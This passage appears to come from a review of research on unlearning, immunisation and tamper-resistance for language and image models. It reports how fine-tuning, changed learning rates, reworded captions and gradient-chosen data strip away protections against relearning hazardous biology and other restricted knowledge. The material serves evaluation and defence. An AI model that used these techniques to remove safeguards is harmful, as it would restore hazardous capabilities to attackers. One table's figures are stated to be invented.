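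| GradDiff | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

RMU was the unlearning method that combined best with editing. Nearly all the edits worked whether they were made before or after unlearning, and WMDP accuracy stayed close to the 29 per cent that RMU reached without editing. GradDiff could do as well in the better order, but when the edits were made by fine-tuning, only about a third of them worked in the other order.

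RMU modified the third layer and MEMIT the fourth to eighth, but the results hardly changed when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made the layers overlap. The use of different layers therefore probably does not explain why the methods are compatible. The researchers attribute the compatibility to precision, since RMU redirects activations only on hazardous text and MEMIT changes particular facts.

The edited facts were unrelated to biosecurity or cybersecurity, which makes this an easy test. Correcting a fact about ordinary virology could interfere more with the unlearning. If new facts are easy to edit into a model after unlearning, there is also a risk that someone with its weights might use the same kind of editing to put hazardous facts back, which these experiments did not test.

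### Unlearning and compression

The next table shows how RMU and Wanda interacted on Llama-3-8B, with Wanda removing 25 per cent of the weights.

| Changes, in order | WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 62 |
| Wanda | 56 | 61 |
| RMU | 29 | 57 |
| RMU, then Wanda | 28.5 | 55.6 |
| Wanda, then RMU | 31.9 | 57.1 |

Pruning after unlearning did not bring the hazardous knowledge back. Unlearning worked slightly less well, by 3.3 points, on a model already pruned with Wanda. That difference is larger than the variation of about half a point between repeated runs. However, unlearning first also left the model with less general knowledge, so some of its advantage may come from broader damage.

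Order mattered more in other combinations. WMDP accuracy differed by 18 points between the two orders for RMU with GPTQ, and by 17 to 22 points for GradDiff with the two pruning methods. Unlearning before compression worked better in these cases too. But GradDiff sometimes worked better when applied after quantisation, and gradient ascent worked better when applied after compression, although it unlearned poorly in either order. On Mistral, the order of RMU and Wanda made no difference to WMDP accuracy.

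Most compression methods require decompressing the model before editing it or applying unlearning. When compression came first, Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore compressed the model again at the end. For example, "Wanda, then RMU" means pruning, unlearning and pruning again.

Heavy compression can also look like successful unlearning. Wanda alone reduced WMDP accuracy to 26 per cent when it removed 65 per cent of the weights, but MMLU accuracy fell to 23 per cent, so the model performed at about chance level on both tests.

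Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tried all six orders of pruning with Wanda, unlearning with RMU and editing with MEMIT. The two orders that began with pruning left more hazardous knowledge in the model than the other four, with WMDP accuracies of 30.8 and 31.3 per cent, compared with 27.6 to 28.2. On the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the same two orders gave 31.5 and 34.7 per cent, compared with 26.3 to 27.4. In the appendix, however, they recommend compressing early, then unlearning, and editing last, an order that gave the highest MMLU score on the original model and kept almost all the edits. A developer mainly concerned with hazardous knowledge has better reason to follow the main text's advice to unlearn before compressing.

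Editing, then pruning, then unlearning gave the lowest WMDP accuracy on the original model, 27.6 per cent. Pruning before unlearning is therefore not always harmful, and results for pairs of changes don't fully predict results for three.

These accuracies were measured before any attacker fine-tunes the model, so they don't show whether compression or editing makes relearning easier. The main WMDP score also averages biosecurity and cybersecurity, which could hide a recovery in one of them.

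### Predicting conflicts without testing every pair

Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, so a developer with several fields and several defences can't test them all. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a quick test, Def\Con, that predicts whether two defences will work together.

In their terms, two defences align if neither increases the risk that the other guards against, or if one helps with both risks. They conflict if the later defence overwrites the earlier one's changes, or if the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, an owner can watermark an image classifier by training it to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a small white square. This is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, and it lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. A later defence that prunes away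 backdoors may also remove the watermark. On a dataset of faces, pruning reduced the watermark's success rate from 100 per cent to zero.

Def\Con uses four questions:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only particular examples or nothing at all, predict alignment.
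3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness such as a backdoor? If not, predict alignment.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict alignment.

Def\Con gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs that earlier studies had examined. Duddu and colleagues had used the earlier literature to design the test, so their 30 new pairs are better evidence. The test was right about 27 of these. It correctly classified all 22 pairs that worked together but only five of the eight that conflicted. Assuming that every pair was compatible would have given 22 right answers.

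Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. For the new pairs, this gives (22/22 + 5/8)/2, or 81 per cent. A simpler rule, which predicts conflict only for defences at the same stage, scored 36 per cent. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the three conflicts that Def\Con had missed and raised its balanced accuracy to 86 per cent.

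Def\Con also missed a conflict that is especially relevant to interference. Adversarial training had made the face classifier correct on 37 per cent of deliberately distorted images. Pruning to remove backdoors then reduced this to zero, although neither defence relied on a weakness that the other removed. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some weights served both defences. Def\Con considers what each defence does and when it acts, so it can't detect a conflict that comes only from shared weights.

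The experiments tested two image classifiers, one for clothing and one for faces, and no language models. The defences dealt with distorted images, poisoned training data, stolen models, unauthorised use of data, privacy and unfair treatment of groups. Some defences added explanations of the model's decisions. The experiments did not include unlearning, refusal training or immunisation.

They also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, although unlearning several fields would usually involve such a pair. Def\Con predicts a conflict for every such pair because the later training changes the whole model. That prediction looks too pessimistic for language models, since JensUn++ removed SUITE's four topics in sequence without bringing the earlier ones back.

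Duddu and colleagues extend the test to three or more defences by checking them in pairs. They tried five sets of three that Def\Con had predicted would work, and all five did. This shows that larger combinations can work, but not how often the test would miss a conflict in one.

### Several defences against one concept

Using several defences to restrict hazardous biology knowledge is a different task from restricting hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in one model. Success at the first task means an attacker must overcome more obstacles to get the biology knowledge. It doesn't show that chemistry knowledge is protected, or that defences for chemistry could be added without weakening those for biology.

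O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the first task with biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which amounted to about 8 per cent of the main pretraining documents. They then added circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to turn the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction while preserving activations on harmless text.

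| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 solved examples | Some resistance | More resistance | Most resistance |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Strong resistance | Much weaker resistance | About the same as filtering, or slightly better |
| Prompt containing the needed information | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning combined with such a prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

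The two defences mostly protect against different attacks. Filtering keeps the model from learning the facts, but the model can still use them when they appear in a prompt. Circuit breaking interferes with that use, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it, even on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. This probably explains the last row, since fine-tuning can disable circuit breaking and leave a filtered model that can use any facts the attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues note that this attack may be of limited help, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it.

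In addition to filtering, the team had another language model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They expected this to make the true facts harder to learn. It seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

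An added defence can also look much more useful before an attack than after it. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 compared with the unfiltered model. With RMU added, the increase was 4.69, more than the 4.09 with DETER, which suppresses medicine during pretraining. Yet RMU added far less resistance to relearning than DETER did. RMU also did more damage in the neighbouring harmless field, biology, where it raised the increase in loss from 0.44 to 1.13.

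The benefit of stacking therefore depends on which two methods are combined and on the attack. For example, BECON's immunisation terms made NPO much harder to undo, at least in a small attack. The filtering experiments did not include refusal training because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or hold conversations.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks available to users who can only send prompts and cannot change the model's weights. The attacks used one prompt at a time. The study found that well-chosen combinations of defences gave substantial safety with little loss of usefulness, and that no single defence was best in every case.

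### A second defence against a different risk

*Defenses at Odds* (2026) comes closer to the problem of protecting several concepts, because it adds a second defence with a different target and then measures the first risk again. Some second defences made the first risk worse. MMLU scores usually stayed within a few percentage points of the undefended model's, so a collapse in general ability does not explain most of these setbacks. This agrees with Kolbeinsson and colleagues' finding that MMLU is a poor guide to whether two changes are compatible. Models whose combined defences included task vectors sometimes lost more general ability.

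The effect can also differ between models. In one combination, NPO was applied second and reduced the risk it targeted from 0.70 to 0.06 on one Llama model and from 0.99 to 0.03 on another. The risk targeted by the earlier defence rose from 0.47 to 0.51 on the first model but fell from 0.53 to 0.41 on the second. A developer who adds chemistry protection to a model already protected against biology would therefore need to measure biology risk again, even if the same combination had worked on another model.

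## Retests and benchmarks of robustness

Most results on immunisation so far come from the groups that designed the methods. These groups usually tested their models with an attack much like the one they had simulated during training. A good result may therefore mean that the model resists relearning in general, or only that it resists relearning through that kind of attack.

### Why a protection can look stronger than it is

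Suppose an image generator can reproduce a painter's style from either the painter's name or a description of the brushwork. If the simulated attacker captions every training picture with the name, immunisation can raise this attacker's loss just by disrupting how the model responds to the name, while the description still works. If the final test also uses the name, the model looks well protected.

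Li and colleagues found signs of this in Stable Diffusion. Immunisation's changes to the cross-attention weights amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111 and other artists' names by 11 to 15, but had almost no effect on random inputs. Much of the protection was therefore tied to that artist's name.

Training settings can cause the same problem. A simulated attacker that takes small steps stays close to the released weights, so the developer may make training hard only in that region. A real attacker who takes larger steps may move outside it.

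### Four immunisation methods under changed conditions

Li and colleagues retested IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and the condition-number method of Zheng, Bai and colleagues. They varied the attacker's data, the training settings and the starting weights, usually one at a time. The table gives the similarity gap ratio (SGR) for IMMA and CLAMP on Stable Diffusion, averaged over five artists. Each model protected a single artist.

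| Change from the original attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training images from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions that describe the style without the name | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Random noise added to the images | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Small image changes chosen with the model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Learning rate three times higher | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
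| Attention weights rescaled, same outputs | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change lowered the ratio for every artist under both methods, but by very different amounts. When Li and colleagues combined the new images, the reworded captions and the gradient-guided changes, IMMA's ratio for Kelly McKernan fell from 23.6 to −1.5, while CLAMP's fell only from 37.2 to 31.9. The results support the claim in the paper's title that immunisation cannot reliably protect models, but they don't show that it never protects them.

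The condition-number method relies on slowing plain gradient descent to slow relearning. In tests on image classifiers, switching the attacker to Adam reduced the ratio from 35.6 to 10.1 on a dataset of vehicle photographs and from 5.6 to 0.9 on a dataset of flowers.

The data used for immunisation also affected the ratio. Li and colleagues immunised classifiers with synthetic pictures generated from the class names, then attacked them with real photographs. On a dataset of car models, the ratio was 6.7, compared with 21.0 when they immunised with real photographs.

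### Several artists in one model

For the multi-concept test, Li and colleagues removed the styles of two or three artists from Stable Diffusion and then immunised it with the official MIMA code. The attacker trained one LoRA adapter on pictures by all the artists in the group. The table gives the ratio for each group, averaged over its artists.

| Artists protected together | Original settings | Reworded captions | Learning rate × 3 | Learning rate × 10 |
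|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eng, Kinkade, McKernan | 25.60 | 12.17 | 5.65 | −5.07 |
| McKernan, Van Gogh | 16.61 | 9.36 | −1.97 | −7.06 |
| Eng, Monet, Edlin | 15.61 | 5.17 | 7.69 | −6.82 |
| Eng, McKernan | 25.27 | 6.09 | 6.01 | −2.25 |
| Mean | 20.77 | 8.20 | 4.35 | −5.30 |

Rewording the captions removed about 60 per cent of the average protection, and the highest learning rate removed all of it. At that rate, the immunised model came closer to the style of every artist in every group than the model without immunisation did, but only by 0.007 to 0.066 on similarity scores with a maximum of 1. For the last group, the ratio of −2.25 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It is safer to conclude that the protection was gone than that immunisation helped the attacker much.

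Single-concept IMMA started from almost the same average, 20.0, and stayed slightly above zero at the highest learning rate. This could mean that protection is more fragile when it covers several concepts, but the tests also differed in other ways. The MIMA groups included Monet, whom the IMMA tests left out, and the attacker in the MIMA tests had to fit several styles into one adapter.

Every attack covered a whole group, so the results also can't show what happens to Kinkade's style when an attacker trains only on McKernan's. This is the interference that a developer of a multi-concept protection would most want to measure.

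### Checking that the attacker gained

The ratio can fall even if the attacker gains nothing. Suppose the ordinary model relearns a style to a score of 60 and the immunised model to 40, for a ratio of 33. If a new learning rate weakens the attack on the ordinary model, so that the model reaches only 45, the ratio drops to 11 even though the immunised model still reaches 40.

Li and colleagues therefore applied each change to both models and reported the scores behind the ratios. When they raised the learning rate tenfold for the MIMA groups, average similarity fell by 0.023–0.039 for the model without immunisation and rose by 0.091–0.157 for the immunised one. Most of the lost protection came from the attack working better on the immunised model.

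They also scored all the pictures of an artist against the same 100 reference images, whatever images the attacker had trained on. They compared the gradient-guided image changes with random noise of the same maximum size. The guided changes lowered the ratio further than the noise did for all five artists under both IMMA and CLAMP, so the attacker benefited from access to the model's gradients. But noise alone also weakened the protection, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

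### Preparing for the changes

Including the expected changes in the simulated attack did not improve protection in Li and colleagues' single-concept tests. When they immunised models with IMMA using five captions instead of one, the average ratio under reworded captions was 8.8, no better than the 9.1 with one caption.

This preparation was fairly weak, however, because all five of the developer's captions contained the artist's name and the attacker's captions did not. A developer who had included descriptions without the name might have done better.

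Preparing for the learning rate is a more direct test because the simulated attacker used the same higher rate as the real attacker, but it did not help either. The average ratio was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 for models immunised at the original rate.

The evidence from language models is less discouraging. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed one weakness in TAR by adding the attack that revealed it to the set of attacks TAR simulates. This may have worked because TAR simulates much longer and more varied attacks than IMMA does. Nobody appears to have tried adding attacks in this way with MIMA, where the developer would have to prepare for each change in every concept.

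### CLAMP on language models

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each immunised model on 238 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Two grading models then judged its replies to 358 other harmful requests.

Under the original attack, CLAMP kept the share of harmful replies between 0.56 and 4.81 per cent. Li and colleagues then used the immunised model's gradients to choose changes to the wording of the attacker's training requests, and the share rose to between 59.84 and 82.34 per cent. When they instead used the best of an equal number of random changes, the share was 45.5 to 67.2 percentage points lower than with the gradient-chosen changes.

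The chosen wording also made harmful fine-tuning more effective on the models without CLAMP, so part of the rise comes from a generally stronger attack. But the difference between the protected and unprotected models largely disappeared.

These experiments changed only the data. The findings on learning rates and rescaled weights come from image models, and it is unclear how far they apply to language models. The language-model tests also combined all kinds of harmful requests into one score.

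### TamperBench

Separate papers on language models are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report protections that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best protections have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other groups.

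TamperBench puts models through nine kinds of tampering. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning on harmful data in various forms, and one alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings, s, and looks for the one that does the most damage:

maximise H(s) subject to U(s) ≥ 0.9 U₀.

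H is the harmfulness of the model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, U is its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and U₀ is that score before tampering. The condition excludes attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 per cent before tampering. A model that damaged might comply with a dangerous request without giving a useful answer.

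Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Scores were about as high in smaller trials with a 32-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

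Among the defended models, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The search compares each model with its own score before tampering, so TAR's result applies to attacks that preserve at least nine tenths of an already low score.

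Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the default settings from the original papers. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Two cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score below 0.1, yet the average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

The benchmark tests only whether models keep refusing. Unlearning or filtered training data could do better, but Hossain and colleagues tested neither. Their results are also of little use for judging interference, because they didn't score biology, chemistry and cybersecurity separately. Attackers may not even need to fine-tune a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that attackers can bypass some safeguards built against fine-tuning without doing any.

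### Eight ways of unlearning biology

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues ran a similar comparison for unlearning. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions during each training run. Adding a published TAR model brought the total to 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

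The table shows six of the methods, each in the version that best balances forgetting and general ability. The WMDP and MMLU columns are percentages, and the conversation score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | WMDP biology, before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.13 |
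| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 0.78 |

Most methods look very robust when the attacker can only write prompts. Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy for every method except TAR, whose models often could not write fluently. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

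The comparison also shows how a summary score can mislead a developer. Che and colleagues ranked the methods by

(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25),

where general ability combines three tests, with half the weight on conversation. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, which gives 0.43/0.45, or 0.96 out of a possible 1. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38 and scored 0.09. The score takes no account of what happens after an attack. The method with the highest score was among the easiest to reverse, and the one with the lowest was the hardest.

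Tampering tests may be useful even for a model that will stay on the provider's servers. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, it recovered at least as much as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unknown prompt might recover.

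Che and colleagues also found that success rates for the 11 attacks tended to rise and fall together across the models. Three factors explained 89 per cent of the variation. If success rates for different concepts also moved together, a developer could estimate a model's robustness on chemistry from tests on biology. The study covered only biology and one base model, so it can't show whether they do, but the same analysis would work on success rates for each concept instead of each attack.

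### Questions that mix restricted and permitted material

Benchmarks usually keep the forget set and the retain set far apart, although real questions often involve both. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), tests what happens when the sets overlap. One example question is whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but botulinum toxin is also a potential weapon, so it is unclear which set the question belongs to.

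BLUR's main test puts two questions into one prompt. In the WMDP version, one question is about hazardous biology or chemistry and the other is about a college subject such as mathematics or astronomy. Hu and colleagues measure how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question survives:

length of the longest common sequence of words / length of the original answer.

For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, this score was 0.23 when the harmless question was asked alone and 0.06 when it shared a prompt with a hazardous one. For NPO, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.06. One model could still roughly explain a theorem of Euler's, but filled its answer with a nonsense symbol when the prompt also asked about a virus.

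The size of the drop is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the combined prompts. A model that answers two questions at once will probably word each answer differently, so some of the drop would occur even without unlearning. The nonsense symbols are better evidence of damage than the scores.

Hu and colleagues ran another test, with a cleaner baseline. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced wrong options with terms common in the hazardous texts, leaving the correct answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent with RMU, but changed by less than one point with gradient ascent, NPO and another method. RMU seems to have trained the model to react to particular words wherever they occur. Restricting three fields would create three sets of such words, each of which could disrupt answers to harmless questions.

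BLUR also includes harmless texts for fine-tuning, at three levels of relatedness to the restricted material. None contains the answers to the test questions. After fine-tuning on closely related text, the overlap between the gradient-ascent model's answers to WMDP questions and the original answers rose from 0.12 to 0.31. Text on general college biology raised it to 0.17, and meaningless filler text raised it to 0.15. The gain from filler text suggests that fine-tuning partly repairs the model's ability to write normally, so not all of the rise is recovered knowledge. For questions about famous people, filler text lowered the scores slightly.

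The relatedness effect matters when several concepts are restricted at once. A hazardous chemistry corpus may be closely related to the hazardous biology that a model has unlearned. An attacker who trains the model on chemistry could then recover some of the biology without any biology data.

### What a test of several concepts has to report

None of these studies measures everything a developer with three restricted fields needs to know. The table below illustrates the missing results by attack and concept. Its figures are invented accuracies on four-option questions for one protected model.

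| Attacker fine-tunes on | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Biology | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Chemistry | 29 | 30 | 27 |
| Cybersecurity | 27 | 26 | 33 |
| All three | 38 | 43 | 34 |

Chemistry is the worst protected concept, since training on biology brings it back to 41 per cent and training on everything brings it to 43. A tester who attacked each concept only with its own data would wrongly call chemistry the best protected, because it would recover to only 30 per cent, compared with 34 and 33 for the other two. The test report should give a separate result for every concept, taken from the most successful attack on it, and should name the weakest.

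The table also shows that retraining a model on biology alone improves its chemistry, but retraining it on chemistry alone hardly improves its biology, so a tester has to try both. Some of the chemistry gain may be new learning, since biology papers contain chemistry. Running the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned hazardous chemistry would show how much of the gain is new.

Three fields can be combined into seven training sets. Running 40 trials of each of TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering on every set would take 2,520 runs per protected model. Because that takes a lot of compute, a tester could reasonably search widely on the single fields and the full mixture, then rerun only the strongest attacks on the pairs. The tester should still report which combinations were left out.

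Evaluators should measure retained ability both before release and after an attack. The test before release shows how much ability ordinary users lose because of the protection, and it should include harmless questions close to each restricted field as well as mixed questions like BLUR's. The test after an attack shows whether the attacker has a useful model or one that merely complies.

The retest by Li and colleagues concentrates on harmful relearning, but a multi-concept test should also cover harmless fine-tuning, because a customer's harmless training can undo a protection by accident. The test should fine-tune the protected model and the ordinary one on a harmless task near each restricted field, using the same number of steps, and compare their performance on that task. It should then check every restricted field again.

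A robustness result means little without the attacker's budget, which includes the number of examples, training steps and settings tried. An attack of 16 steps with known settings takes far less training than a 500-step attack repeated 40 times, which totals 20,000 steps. The tester should also state what the attacker could change, since a model that resists attack at one learning rate may fail at another.

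### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can accept all these results and still argue that a breakable protection is worth having. Many people who might misuse a model have limited skill, money or patience, and each additional obstacle will put some of them off. On this view, a protected model should be compared with an unprotected one.

The TamperBench results give the argument some support. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against this attack, post-attack harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence they tried.

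Protection against weak attacks is useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because the company limits the amount of training, can screen the data, and can cut off a customer who keeps trying. Each new attacker also has to overcome the protection again.

When a model's weights are open, one group that removes a protection may remove it for everyone. If a skilled group spends 1,000 hours removing a protection and publishes the result, and 500 people download it, the work averages two hours per download, and the downloaders need no skill. How much the protection helps then depends on whether anyone capable of breaking it would share the result, and on how quickly others could find it.

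The extra training needed to relearn a concept also has to be large in absolute terms. If relearning took 16 steps before, making it a hundred times slower raises that to only 1,600, and O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000 steps in their tests of filtered models. With several concepts, the estimate for each one also has to allow for any faster route through a neighbouring field.

A protection that makes hazardous knowledge harder to recover could backfire if it leads a company to publish the weights of a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. The company might do so because the protection did well against a simulated attacker. If the protection then fails against an attacker who trains with a different learning rate, the hazardous knowledge will be easier to obtain than if the company had never had the protection.
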